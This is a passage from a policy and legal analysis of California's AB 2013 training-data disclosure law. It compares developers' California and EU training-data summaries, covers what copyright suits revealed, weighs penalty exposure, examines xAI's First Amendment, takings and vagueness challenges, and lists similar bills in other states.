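Johnston also argues that Anthropic left out important data. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" and scanned the books it obtained, but the filing does not mention scanned books. He adds that the filing lists no audio although Claude has a voice mode, but concedes that separate speech software could explain this. His headline complaint is that a detection program classified the whole filing as AI-generated. This matters less than the gaps, because a company could use AI to write an accurate summary,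 and the gaps would be just as serious if a lawyer had written the filing.

### What was already public

Most of the content in these filings was not new. Anthropic's privacy policy lists much the same sources: the public internet, commercial agreements, users and paid workers, and data the company generates. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published in December 2025, already quoted the company's description of its web crawler, the software that collects pages for training. Meta's use of public posts had been publicly disputed since at least 2024, when Ireland's privacy regulator objected to it.

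The facts most likely to be new are OpenAI's two dates and Inflection AI's storage figure, but none of them would help an illustrator find out whether a model was trained on her drawings.

The Stanford report on Anthropic is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build and distribute their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. xAI tied for the lowest overall score in that edition, 14. The edition also found that developers were especially secretive about training data.

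Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which added new questions and new companies, including xAI. Even so, the index gives little reason to think that developers were voluntarily becoming more open just before AB 2013 took effect. It came out too early to measure the law's effect. Shen and colleagues also caution that the purpose of each of the index's data questions is unclear, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better protection for artists or users.

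### Who filed, and what happens after a new release

Specialist lawyers disagreed about which developers had complied. Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their documentation by 1 January. On 16 January, Goodwin noted a lack of published documents from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers post their summaries on their own websites under any title they like, so it is hard to tell whether a summary is unpublished or just hasn't been found.

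xAI did publish a summary, although it was suing to block the law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes it as another list of broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston considers it about as vague as OpenAI's.

Goodwin expected other developers to base their filings on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, the earliest interpretations of "high-level summary" could become standard without court approval. At least one smaller company, the writing-tool maker QuillBot, has prepared for several laws at once. Its *AI Models and Training Data* cites the California section "and similar, applicable laws".

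AB 2013 requires documentation for each substantial modification, but a page that describes all of a company's systems in general terms can stay accurate through many releases, so the company never has to say what changed. OpenAI's page shows how many days ago the company updated it but has no version number or list of changes, so a returning reader cannot tell whether OpenAI added information for a new model.

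### OpenAI under two laws

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the summary is partly meant to help people exercise their copyright and personal data rights.

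The developer first selects a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It then answers questions about public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model in Europe, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

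OpenAI published its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the day before the model's European release. The summary shows what the company discloses when it fills out a form with more specific questions.

| | California page | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All | GPT-6 Astra and later releases based on it |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
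| Named datasets | None | Common Crawl |
| Crawling | Not mentioned | By GPTBot, with data from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest data | Collection continues | 6 August 2026 |
| User data | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |
| First use of the data | 2021 | Not asked |
| Works under copyright | Some data may be protected | Not asked directly, but describes how it respects opt-outs |

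OpenAI wrote both documents, so a difference in corporate culture cannot explain the contrast. The form and the threat of a fine probably explain most of it, though the comparison does not show which mattered more. Secrecy also cannot explain the California page's lack of detail, at least since September, because OpenAI could link to the EU summary without revealing anything more. The page refers readers only to OpenAI's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models.

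OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source of text, so a blogger can check whether her site is in Common Crawl's public index of collected pages. Finding it there would not prove that OpenAI trained on her posts, because the company filters the data. The disclosure is less useful to an illustrator, because it does not name Common Crawl as a source of images.

The size bands reveal very little. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which would have put the model in the top band for text. A model trained on ten times as much would fall in the same band. Open Future had proposed its own template, and its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures.

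The two documents also give different dates. In its California disclosure, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018, but the EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. That period must include pages that someone else collected. Both dates can therefore be true, but the California law requires developers to state when "the data in the datasets were collected", and the earlier date seems to fit that wording better.

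### What the EU summary still withholds

The Commission's form asks companies to list the most relevant domain names they crawled, which its instructions define as the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, so its answer appears to fall well short. A newspaper or an art-sharing site cannot tell from this answer whether OpenAI crawled its pages.

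OpenAI also does not name its data partners, its private datasets or the third-party models that generated some of its synthetic data. It does not disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources, which is probably the information competitors would most like to have.

OpenAI gave an especially evasive answer to the standard form's question about whether the company has signed commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders. The versions that xAI and Google completed offer only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI's has a third box, "Other", which the company ticked. OpenAI explained that it enters "broad partnerships" that may include access to content that is not public.

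### xAI and Google in Europe

xAI argues in its lawsuit that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, according to Popular AI. Yet in Europe it had already published one. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) covered the model's July release, and an updated version appeared on 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 came out.

The August summary puts xAI in the top size band for all four types of data. It lists posts, images and videos from the social network X as sources, gives January 2024 to June 2026 as the crawling period, and reports commercial licenses for text and images but not for audio or video. It also discloses that Grok 4.6 was trained on anonymized records of people's work in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Eight months earlier, xAI had scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, so a mandatory form can apparently get some information even from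 a reluctant developer.

The Cursor data also shows what updates can reveal. Because the summary is about a particular model, xAI had to explain what it had added for the new one. It would not have had to do so on a general page about all its systems.

xAI names no outside dataset. In the part of the form for listing large public datasets, it writes that the data came from publicly available sources on the internet. Some of its wording is identical to OpenAI's. Both companies describe their data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", and their sentences about where synthetic data is useful match almost word for word. Readers can learn little about either company's models from wording that fits both equally well. It is unclear whether one company borrowed from the other or both used a common draft.

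Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is even vaguer. This single document covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from an image generator to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google lists sectors such as education, government, law and research when asked for large public datasets, and gives much the same list when asked for domain names. The first version is dated 2 July 2026, about seven months after Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in Europe and one month before the AI Office could issue fines.

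Google's timing fits a wider pattern. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that many more developers had published summaries by early August. The group found 39 and thought another 20 were due, so it found about two-thirds of the expected total. It had to search for them because no single registry holds them all, as the online dataset *EU AI Act* notes. The approach of enforcement seems to have led more developers to publish, but Google's example suggests that their summaries were not necessarily informative.

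### What copyright lawsuits have revealed

Developers have disclosed their most specific information about training data in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some of these become public through rulings and unsealed filings.

A lawsuit by authors against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded books from three pirated collections, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup put the total at more than seven million copies. Court records in a separate case against Meta showed that Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen. On its California disclosure page, Meta says only that the copyright status of its data depends on the data and the law.

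Johnston argues that Anthropic should have named the three collections in its AB 2013 filing, because the law covers systems released since 2022. Whether the law required this depends on how Anthropic used them. AB 2013 applies to data "used by the developer to train" a system, so a company would not have to disclose books that it downloaded and kept but never used to develop a released model. If Anthropic did use the books that way, its filing should at least have been clearer than "may include".

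Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement also let some authors search a list of the works it covered, which gave them something close to the yes-or-no answer that AB 2013 does not provide. But the list showed which books Anthropic had downloaded, not which it had trained on. It also left out books without a timely copyright registration, so a book's absence did not mean that Anthropic had never copied it.

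Courts can go further and let plaintiffs inspect the training data itself, as a ruling described by Shen and colleagues did in a case against OpenAI. An inspector who searches for exact phrases could still miss paraphrases and translations. A model's output is also imperfect evidence of what its developer used, because research that Shen and colleagues cite found that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on that exact text.

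Litigation is an expensive way to learn what is in a dataset. Much of what plaintiffs see stays confidential, and a settlement can end the process before more comes out. Litigation also gives developers a reason to be vague in what they publish. Davis+Gilbert predicted that AB 2013 would make it easier to determine whether AI systems infringe copyright. Shen and colleagues suggest that a company might rationally risk a small penalty for poor disclosure rather than give evidence to people who could sue it for much more.

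### Which questions a description can answer

Shen and colleagues distinguish describing data from giving access to it, and they use this distinction to work out the minimum disclosure each goal requires. They count facts about the supply chain, such as who collected the data and under what license, as description. AB 2013 and the EU template require almost nothing beyond description.

| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Do the California filings provide it? |
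|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | Description | Barely, since they mostly answer "may" |
| Find out whether a model used one's own name or likeness | Yes-or-no answer | No |
| Find out whether a model used a particular book or drawing | Yes-or-no answer | No |
| Check whether a test question was in the training data | Yes-or-no answer | No |
| Check compliance with licensing law | Description of licenses | Only in general terms |
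| Judge whether the data represents the population | Samples or full access | No |
| Choose a product whose data workers were fairly paid | Description of workers and pay | No, and the law does not ask |

The third goal in the table was one of the main reasons copyright owners wanted a disclosure law. No developer could meet this goal by writing a longer summary, because it requires a different kind of information.

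A developer offering a search tool for its training data would have to decide whether a cropped image or a lightly edited article counts as a match, and outsiders could not verify a negative result without seeing the data. Shen and colleagues discuss technical aids such as canaries, which are unique markers that an author hides in her work before publication. If a model later shows signs of having learned the marker, she has good evidence that the developer used the work. Canaries still need to be made hard to remove, and they don't help with works already published without them.

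The filings also illustrate the impact gap. A customer who wants a chatbot trained without copyrighted works or personal information cannot use the filings to choose one, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI all leave open the possibility that their data contains both. Shen and colleagues expected this, since developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can.

Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules to serve journalists and other intermediaries instead. Those readers would need dataset names or figures, and the California filings contain almost none.

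### Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law

The third weakness is enforcement. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the amount the state could collect from a large developer depends on how a court counts violations. The table shows a hypothetical case in which an inadequate summary stayed online from 1 January to 5 December 2026, with invented figures of 20 covered releases and 1 million Californian users.

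| If each of these is a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 1 | $2,500 |
| A topic the summary fails to answer | 12 | $30,000 |
| A release without proper documentation | 20 | $50,000 |
| A day online | 339 | $847,500 |
| A Californian user | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The first four totals in the table are trivial for a frontier developer. The firm in the theory section's example would disclose fully only if the fine exceeded $500 million. At $2,500 per violation, that would take more than 200,000 violations, and only counting violations by user produces that many.

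It is possible but doubtful that a court would count one violation per user. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false statements, not by the number of statements. The state could argue that every user of an undocumented chatbot is in a similar position. The developer would answer that a salesman misled each of those customers in person, whereas hardly any of its users opened the page. Judges can also set a penalty well below the maximum.

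A court order to publish the missing details might worry a developer more than a fine would, but a judge would first have to decide what a "high-level summary" should contain.

Private lawsuits are a weaker threat. Shen and colleagues explain that a private plaintiff must have lost money because of the violation and can win only restitution or an order to comply, not civil penalties. An illustrator would have to show that the missing disclosure cost her money, which is harder than showing a developer copied her work. If she can prove copying, a copyright claim offers her more. Competitors sometimes sue over misleading food labels, as the juice company POM Wonderful did against Coca-Cola, but an AI developer with an equally vague disclosure page has little reason to draw a court's attention to a rival's page.

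No enforcement action over AB 2013 is publicly known. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the state had not yet enforced the law, and in late November Popular AI still described enforcement only as a possibility. However, the state's Justice Department has requested money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, which suggests that California does not regard the law as purely symbolic.

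If the department does act, it would probably do best to start with the topics that require a specific fact. California's privacy agency has brought cases against data brokers for failing to register, which is fairly easy to prove. A missing date is similarly easy to prove. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the dates on which they first used their datasets, and neither Anthropic nor Meta gives one. Meta explains that it adds data continuously, so "there is no single date on which all datasets were first used." But the law requires "dates", in the plural, and a court could find Meta's answer inadequate without having to define "high-level summary".

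## Court challenges to training-data disclosure

xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. The suit has required a federal judge to interpret the law, but xAI has not blocked it so far. Still, the case suggests that AB 2013 would be harder to defend if California demanded more detail than developers have chosen to give.

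### From the complaint to the appeal

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short summary that it described as free of trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company maintained that the law required more than this, and that anything more would expose how it trains its Grok models. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI until the case was over. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

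Judge Jesus Bernal first had to decide whether xAI could sue over a penalty that nobody had threatened. California argued that xAI could not, but would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026), xAI complained that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law. Bernal let the case proceed because xAI had published little and wanted to publish no more, and so faced a credible risk of enforcement. California might have ended the dispute by accepting xAI's summary of its training data, but every other developer could then have treated that summary as the standard.

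Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The court heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused his proceedings in the meantime, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could still gather evidence and try again if California wins.

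### Three levels of First Amendment review

The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. But governments routinely require companies to state facts, for example on food labels and loan contracts. How much disclosure a government can require depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show | Who favors it for AB 2013 |
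|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures by a business | The rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Bernal |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and fits it closely | xAI |

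The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no fee if they lost. The Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. *Central Hudson*, from 1980, was about a ban on an electric utility's advertising.

AB 2013 specifies what developers must tell the public, and courts in the Ninth Circuit apply strict scrutiny to such rules unless the speech is commercial. The Supreme Court has often defined commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A page about training data does not fit that definition. Bernal relied instead on a broader one from *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report on their prices. The vote was 2–1, PYMNTS reported. Under *Stolfi*, a disclosure can be commercial if it informs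 people about a purchase they might make. Someone choosing between chatbots is in that position, even if the chatbots are free.

Bernal then had to choose between the two commercial-speech tests. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasons. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, the easier test for California to meet. But he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. His choice was therefore based on precedent, not on a view that AB 2013 was political.

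xAI told the court that consumers care how well a model performs, not what went into it. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Someone might want to know, for instance, whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers. But he added that evidence might later show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law goes further than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, though not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

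The published summaries are probably xAI's best evidence on this point. Bernal's hypothetical consumer could not learn from OpenAI's California page whether the company had trained its models on medical journals. If most developers answer most questions with "may", California will struggle to show that their pages directly help anyone choose a product.

### Why an earlier disclosure law failed

California has lost a similar case before. A 2022 law, AB 587, made large social media companies report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., then a separate company that Elon Musk also owned, challenged the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In December 2023, Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to block it. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in September 2024. It held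 that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies express views on contested political questions, and it applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

xAI cited *X Corp.* and tried to show that AB 2013 was political too. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that California wanted to influence what Grok says by exposing what Grok learns from. Bernal answered that those words came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator. Nothing in AB 2013 asks a developer whether its data is biased or what it thinks about bias. On that reasoning, the difference from *X Corp.* is that a social media company had to explain its judgment of what counts as extremism, whereas a developer has to say what its data is and where it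 came from.

The distinction is sound for most of the twelve topics but weaker for the requirement to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, because developers must give an explanation as well as a fact.

xAI also argued that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts security and military systems but not, for example, a model for creative writing, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. Sokhansanj considers this weak. The exemptions depend on what a system is for, and a military model gets one whatever opinions its developer holds.

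### Where the power to require disclosure would end

xAI has a better argument in its objection to *Stolfi* itself. The drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear that case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and xAI supported them in March 2026 with its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Almost any fact about a company might affect somebody's decision to buy. Shoppers might like to know how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or whether a carmaker privately thinks a rival's SUV is better. If a disclosure counts as commercial because buyers might find it useful, and then passes the *Central Hudson* test for the same reason, the test excludes very little.

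The brief quotes a warning from Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, that there would be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose." He made it as an appeals judge in a 2014 case about meat labels that told shoppers which country an animal came from, but he voted to uphold the labels. A judge can therefore share xAI's worry and still accept a particular rule.

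California replies that AB 2013 requires disclosure of facts that help people compare products. "That is classic commercial speech," the attorney general wrote in July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and nearly 30 scholars and organizations, adds that commercial speech has never been limited to offers to sell. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organization's own brief, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products, and that AB 2013 does not unduly burden xAI.

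At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. One possible limit is that the state could demand only factual information about a product people can already use, not opinions, internal debates or future plans. The state could then still require most of the disclosures in AB 2013, but it could not require a carmaker to disclose its view of a rival.

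Nine days before that argument, the Ninth Circuit had drawn a line of this kind in a dispute over California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the outcome:

- Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue must report emissions from sources they own or control, and from the energy they buy.
- The state probably cannot make them report indirect emissions, such as those of their suppliers and customers.
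- It probably cannot make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

AB 2013 looks more like the part that survived. A developer knows when it collected its data and whether it paid for it, much as a factory owner can measure the factory's emissions. A few of the topics AB 2013 covers are closer to the parts that failed. For example, a developer has to make a partly legal judgment about other people's material to say whether scraped pages contain protected works. The comparison is only suggestive, because the court could treat a training-data summary differently for reasons that did not arise with emissions.

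### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. The case concerned test data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before selling a product. Monsanto objected when the agency gained the power to disclose some of that data.

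Whether disclosing Monsanto's data could be a taking depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. That promise gave Monsanto an expectation that the Constitution protected, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted before 1972, when it had received no promise, or after 1978, when the law openly allowed disclosure and the company submitted its data anyway.

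Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it covers systems released since January 2022. xAI released models both before and after the signing, according to the dates in its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Model | Release | Status of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
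| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed |

xAI's claim is strongest for Grok-1, since the company could not have known that releasing the model in California would later oblige it to describe the data. It cannot avoid the duty now by withdrawing Grok-1, because the law also covers retired systems. For Grok-3 and later models, xAI chose to enter the market with the law already on the books, much as Monsanto had after 1978. Even for Grok-1, California had never specifically promised to keep training data confidential. xAI relies on the state's general protection of trade secrets.

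xAI advances two versions of the takings claim. The more ambitious is that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, however good the state's reasons, because a secret is worthless once everyone knows it. It compares this to a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. The owner of a field and the owner of a secret both lose the right to keep others out. But the Ninth Circuit rejected this approach for trade secrets in *Stolfi*. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of nobody who had ever won with it.

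The more conventional version uses three factors from the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Penn Central*, a dispute over building above New York's Grand Central Terminal.

**Economic damage.** xAI told the court that rivals would immediately buy or collect any data source they learned they were missing. This is plausible, since gas companies in Pennsylvania copied one another's published fracking recipes. But a developer can state that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh's example is a new rule of thumb for choosing good data, which would stay secret even after a developer disclosed that it chooses its data.

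**The character of the government's action.** California is setting a condition for doing business in the state, for a public reason, rather than seizing xAI's data for its own use. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest is less obvious than with food ingredients, and that reporting to a regulator might satisfy part of that interest with less damage.

**Reasonable expectations.** In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that drug companies should expect more disclosure rules because their industry is highly regulated. AI development was not highly regulated in 2023, so this part of *Stolfi* helps California less than the part about speech. Hattingh argues that the industry's newness also works against xAI, because governments everywhere were considering AI laws and a company could hardly assume that none would pass.

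Oregon's drug law also has companies report to a state agency, which may publish trade secrets only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. AB 2013 lacks this safeguard because developers post the information themselves. xAI can cite a 2002 decision in which another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed the ingredients of each cigarette brand. But that law required a list of ingredients, and the "high-level summary" required by AB 2013 may contain nothing so specific.

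Bernal did not address all of these questions, because he found that xAI had not identified a secret. xAI described in detail how it protects its data, with restricted access, confidentiality agreements and simulated security breaches. These measures show that the company keeps secrets, but not that AB 2013 would reveal one. xAI's examples were mostly hypothetical, such as a developer that trains a legal model on Justia, a website of court decisions, while its rivals use the courts' own sites. xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

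xAI could repair this. Courts often let a company describe its secrets in sealed documents, so proving a secret need not destroy it.

A harder problem for xAI is that its rivals have complied. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries "without apparent difficulty", in Sokhansanj's words, and neither has complained of losing a secret. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show that publishing a similar one would hurt it more. That is difficult because xAI published its own summary in December and announced that it gave nothing away. xAI has since posted more detailed summaries for European regulators, which weakens its claim further because the information in them is no longer secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic revealed so little that their experience cannot show how much harm naming every dataset would cause.

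Even if AB 2013 takes a trade secret, an injunction may be the wrong remedy. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. If xAI also had to wait and sue for compensation, its information would already be public, and the dispute would be over how much it was owed.

### The dispute over "high-level summary"

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires, or if officials can enforce it as they please. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that it refers to data used in "training" in one place and "development" in another. It also complained that the law's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive, so a developer could cover them all and still not know whether it had disclosed enough.

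Bernal was not persuaded at this stage. He wrote that the phrase "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity standing alone", but that a precise list follows it. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without trouble. He left the difference between training and development for later, when the court would have evidence of what legislators meant and how the industry uses the terms. xAI also asked whether the law covers systems licensed from someone else, but Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not claimed to have any.

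He explains which topics a developer must address but not how much it must write about each, and xAI's complaint on that point seems justified.

It is less clear that the uncertainty has harmed anyone. xAI predicted that a vague law would make developers reveal too much for fear of breaking it, but the companies that filed summaries revealed little. A developer might have a stronger claim of harm if California began to punish thin summaries. It could then argue that the law had not made clear that such summaries were inadequate, and that the state had taken no action against similar ones for months.

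### The state's bind

California can defend AB 2013 most easily if it requires developers to disclose little, but the law would then do little to constrain them. How much disclosure the state requires also affects each of xAI's claims differently.

| | If general summaries are enough | If developers must name datasets and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weak claim, since the pages reveal nothing valuable | Stronger claim, especially for older models |
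| Compelled speech | Light burden, but little help to consumers | More help to consumers, but a heavier burden |
| Vagueness | Little practical harm | Stronger claim, since the text does not specify the detail |
| What readers learn | Mostly what they already knew | Possibly which works a developer used |

The table's speech row shows a problem for the state in both columns. *Central Hudson* requires a law to advance a substantial government interest without burdening more speech than necessary. A law that accepts a summary revealing nothing passes the second part of that test but may fail the first. California would much prefer the *Zauderer* test, which would require it to prove much less about the law's benefits.

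xAI has a matching difficulty. To show that it stands to lose valuable secrets, it has to argue that AB 2013 demands a great deal of detail. It also argues that nobody can tell how much detail the law demands. A company may make both arguments in the alternative, but a judge who thinks the law requires only generalities can use that reading to reject the trade-secret claim and ease the vagueness problem too.

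Courts could therefore easily uphold AB 2013 by reading it narrowly. Such a ruling would be a win for the attorney general, but it would disappoint illustrators who want to know whether a developer copied their drawings. It could also bind California if the state later argued that "high-level summary" had always required more.

The legislature has better options than the attorney general. It could list the exact facts developers must disclose, apply the new duty only to future models, and let developers send their most sensitive details to a regulator. These changes would answer much of the vagueness claim and weaken the claim about expectations. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A similar exemption in AB 2013 would make the law easier to defend in court, but developers might use it as freely as fracking companies used theirs.

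### Effects outside California

A state law can also be unconstitutional because it interferes with trade between states. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) removed much of that risk for disclosure rules that reach developers everywhere. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. Producers argued that one state may not control farming in another, but the Court rejected that argument.

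In *Ross*, all nine justices rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws with large effects in other states, and the Court dismissed the producers' suit by 5 votes to 4. A state law can still fail if it favors local companies, or if it burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state. AB 2013 treats developers in San Francisco and Texas alike, and writing the web page it requires costs less than rebuilding a barn, as the producers in *Ross* faced. xAI's motion did not raise the issue, but business groups made a claim of this kind against the climate laws, and the court dismissed it early on, according to Mondaq. *Ross* therefore protects market-access rules in general, which matters to any state that hopes to influence companies based elsewhere.

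### What a broad ruling would change

If xAI won on vagueness or trade secrets, a court could strike down AB 2013 without affecting many other laws. A broad ruling on compelled speech could affect far more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny could threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and perhaps nearly any disclosure law. Removing trade secrets from a document would not resolve the compelled-speech objection, because the company would still have to publish the rest.

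The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in its nine states, so judges in New York and Illinois could disagree. Even xAI accepts in its Supreme Court brief that health and safety warnings may deserve the lenient test because governments have long required them. A state could more easily try that argument for a rule about catastrophic risks than for one about training data.

A narrower defeat could also matter, because if the Ninth Circuit confirms that *Central Hudson* applies, states will have to gather evidence that each disclosure helps someone, and companies will have more grounds to ask for injunctions. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, told Transformer that laws could then end up "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably." Rashkovich, who is not neutral, expects California to win.

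xAI is pressing its case against state AI laws in other courts too. On 9 April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). As Colorado passed it in 2024, that act required developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to give business customers "high-level summaries" of the types of data used in training. Colorado belongs to a different federal circuit, so xAI could win there and lose in California, or the reverse.

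Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for every state, and *PhRMA v. O'Day* gives it a chance to do so. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the petition asks whether the middle test is right for disclosures meant to correct "information asymmetries", and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion, which it does in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation. If the justices take the case and reject *Stolfi*, Bernal's ruling will lose its main support, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about xAI.

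## Other states' laws and federal attempts to override them

Congress could preempt state AI laws, but it had not done so by December 2026. Hardly any other states had copied AB 2013 by then. States followed California's frontier safety law much more readily, and the main bill in Congress targets that kind of law.

### Few copies of AB 2013

Legislators in Washington, New York and Virginia have proposed close copies of AB 2013, and two other states took a narrower approach.

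| State | Measure | Who learns what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | HB 1168 | The public, about training data | Introduced in 2025, not known to have become law |
| New York | S 6955 and A 6578 | The public, about training data | Introduced in 2025, not known to have become law |
| Virginia | HB 2250 | The public, about training data | Failed in 2025 |
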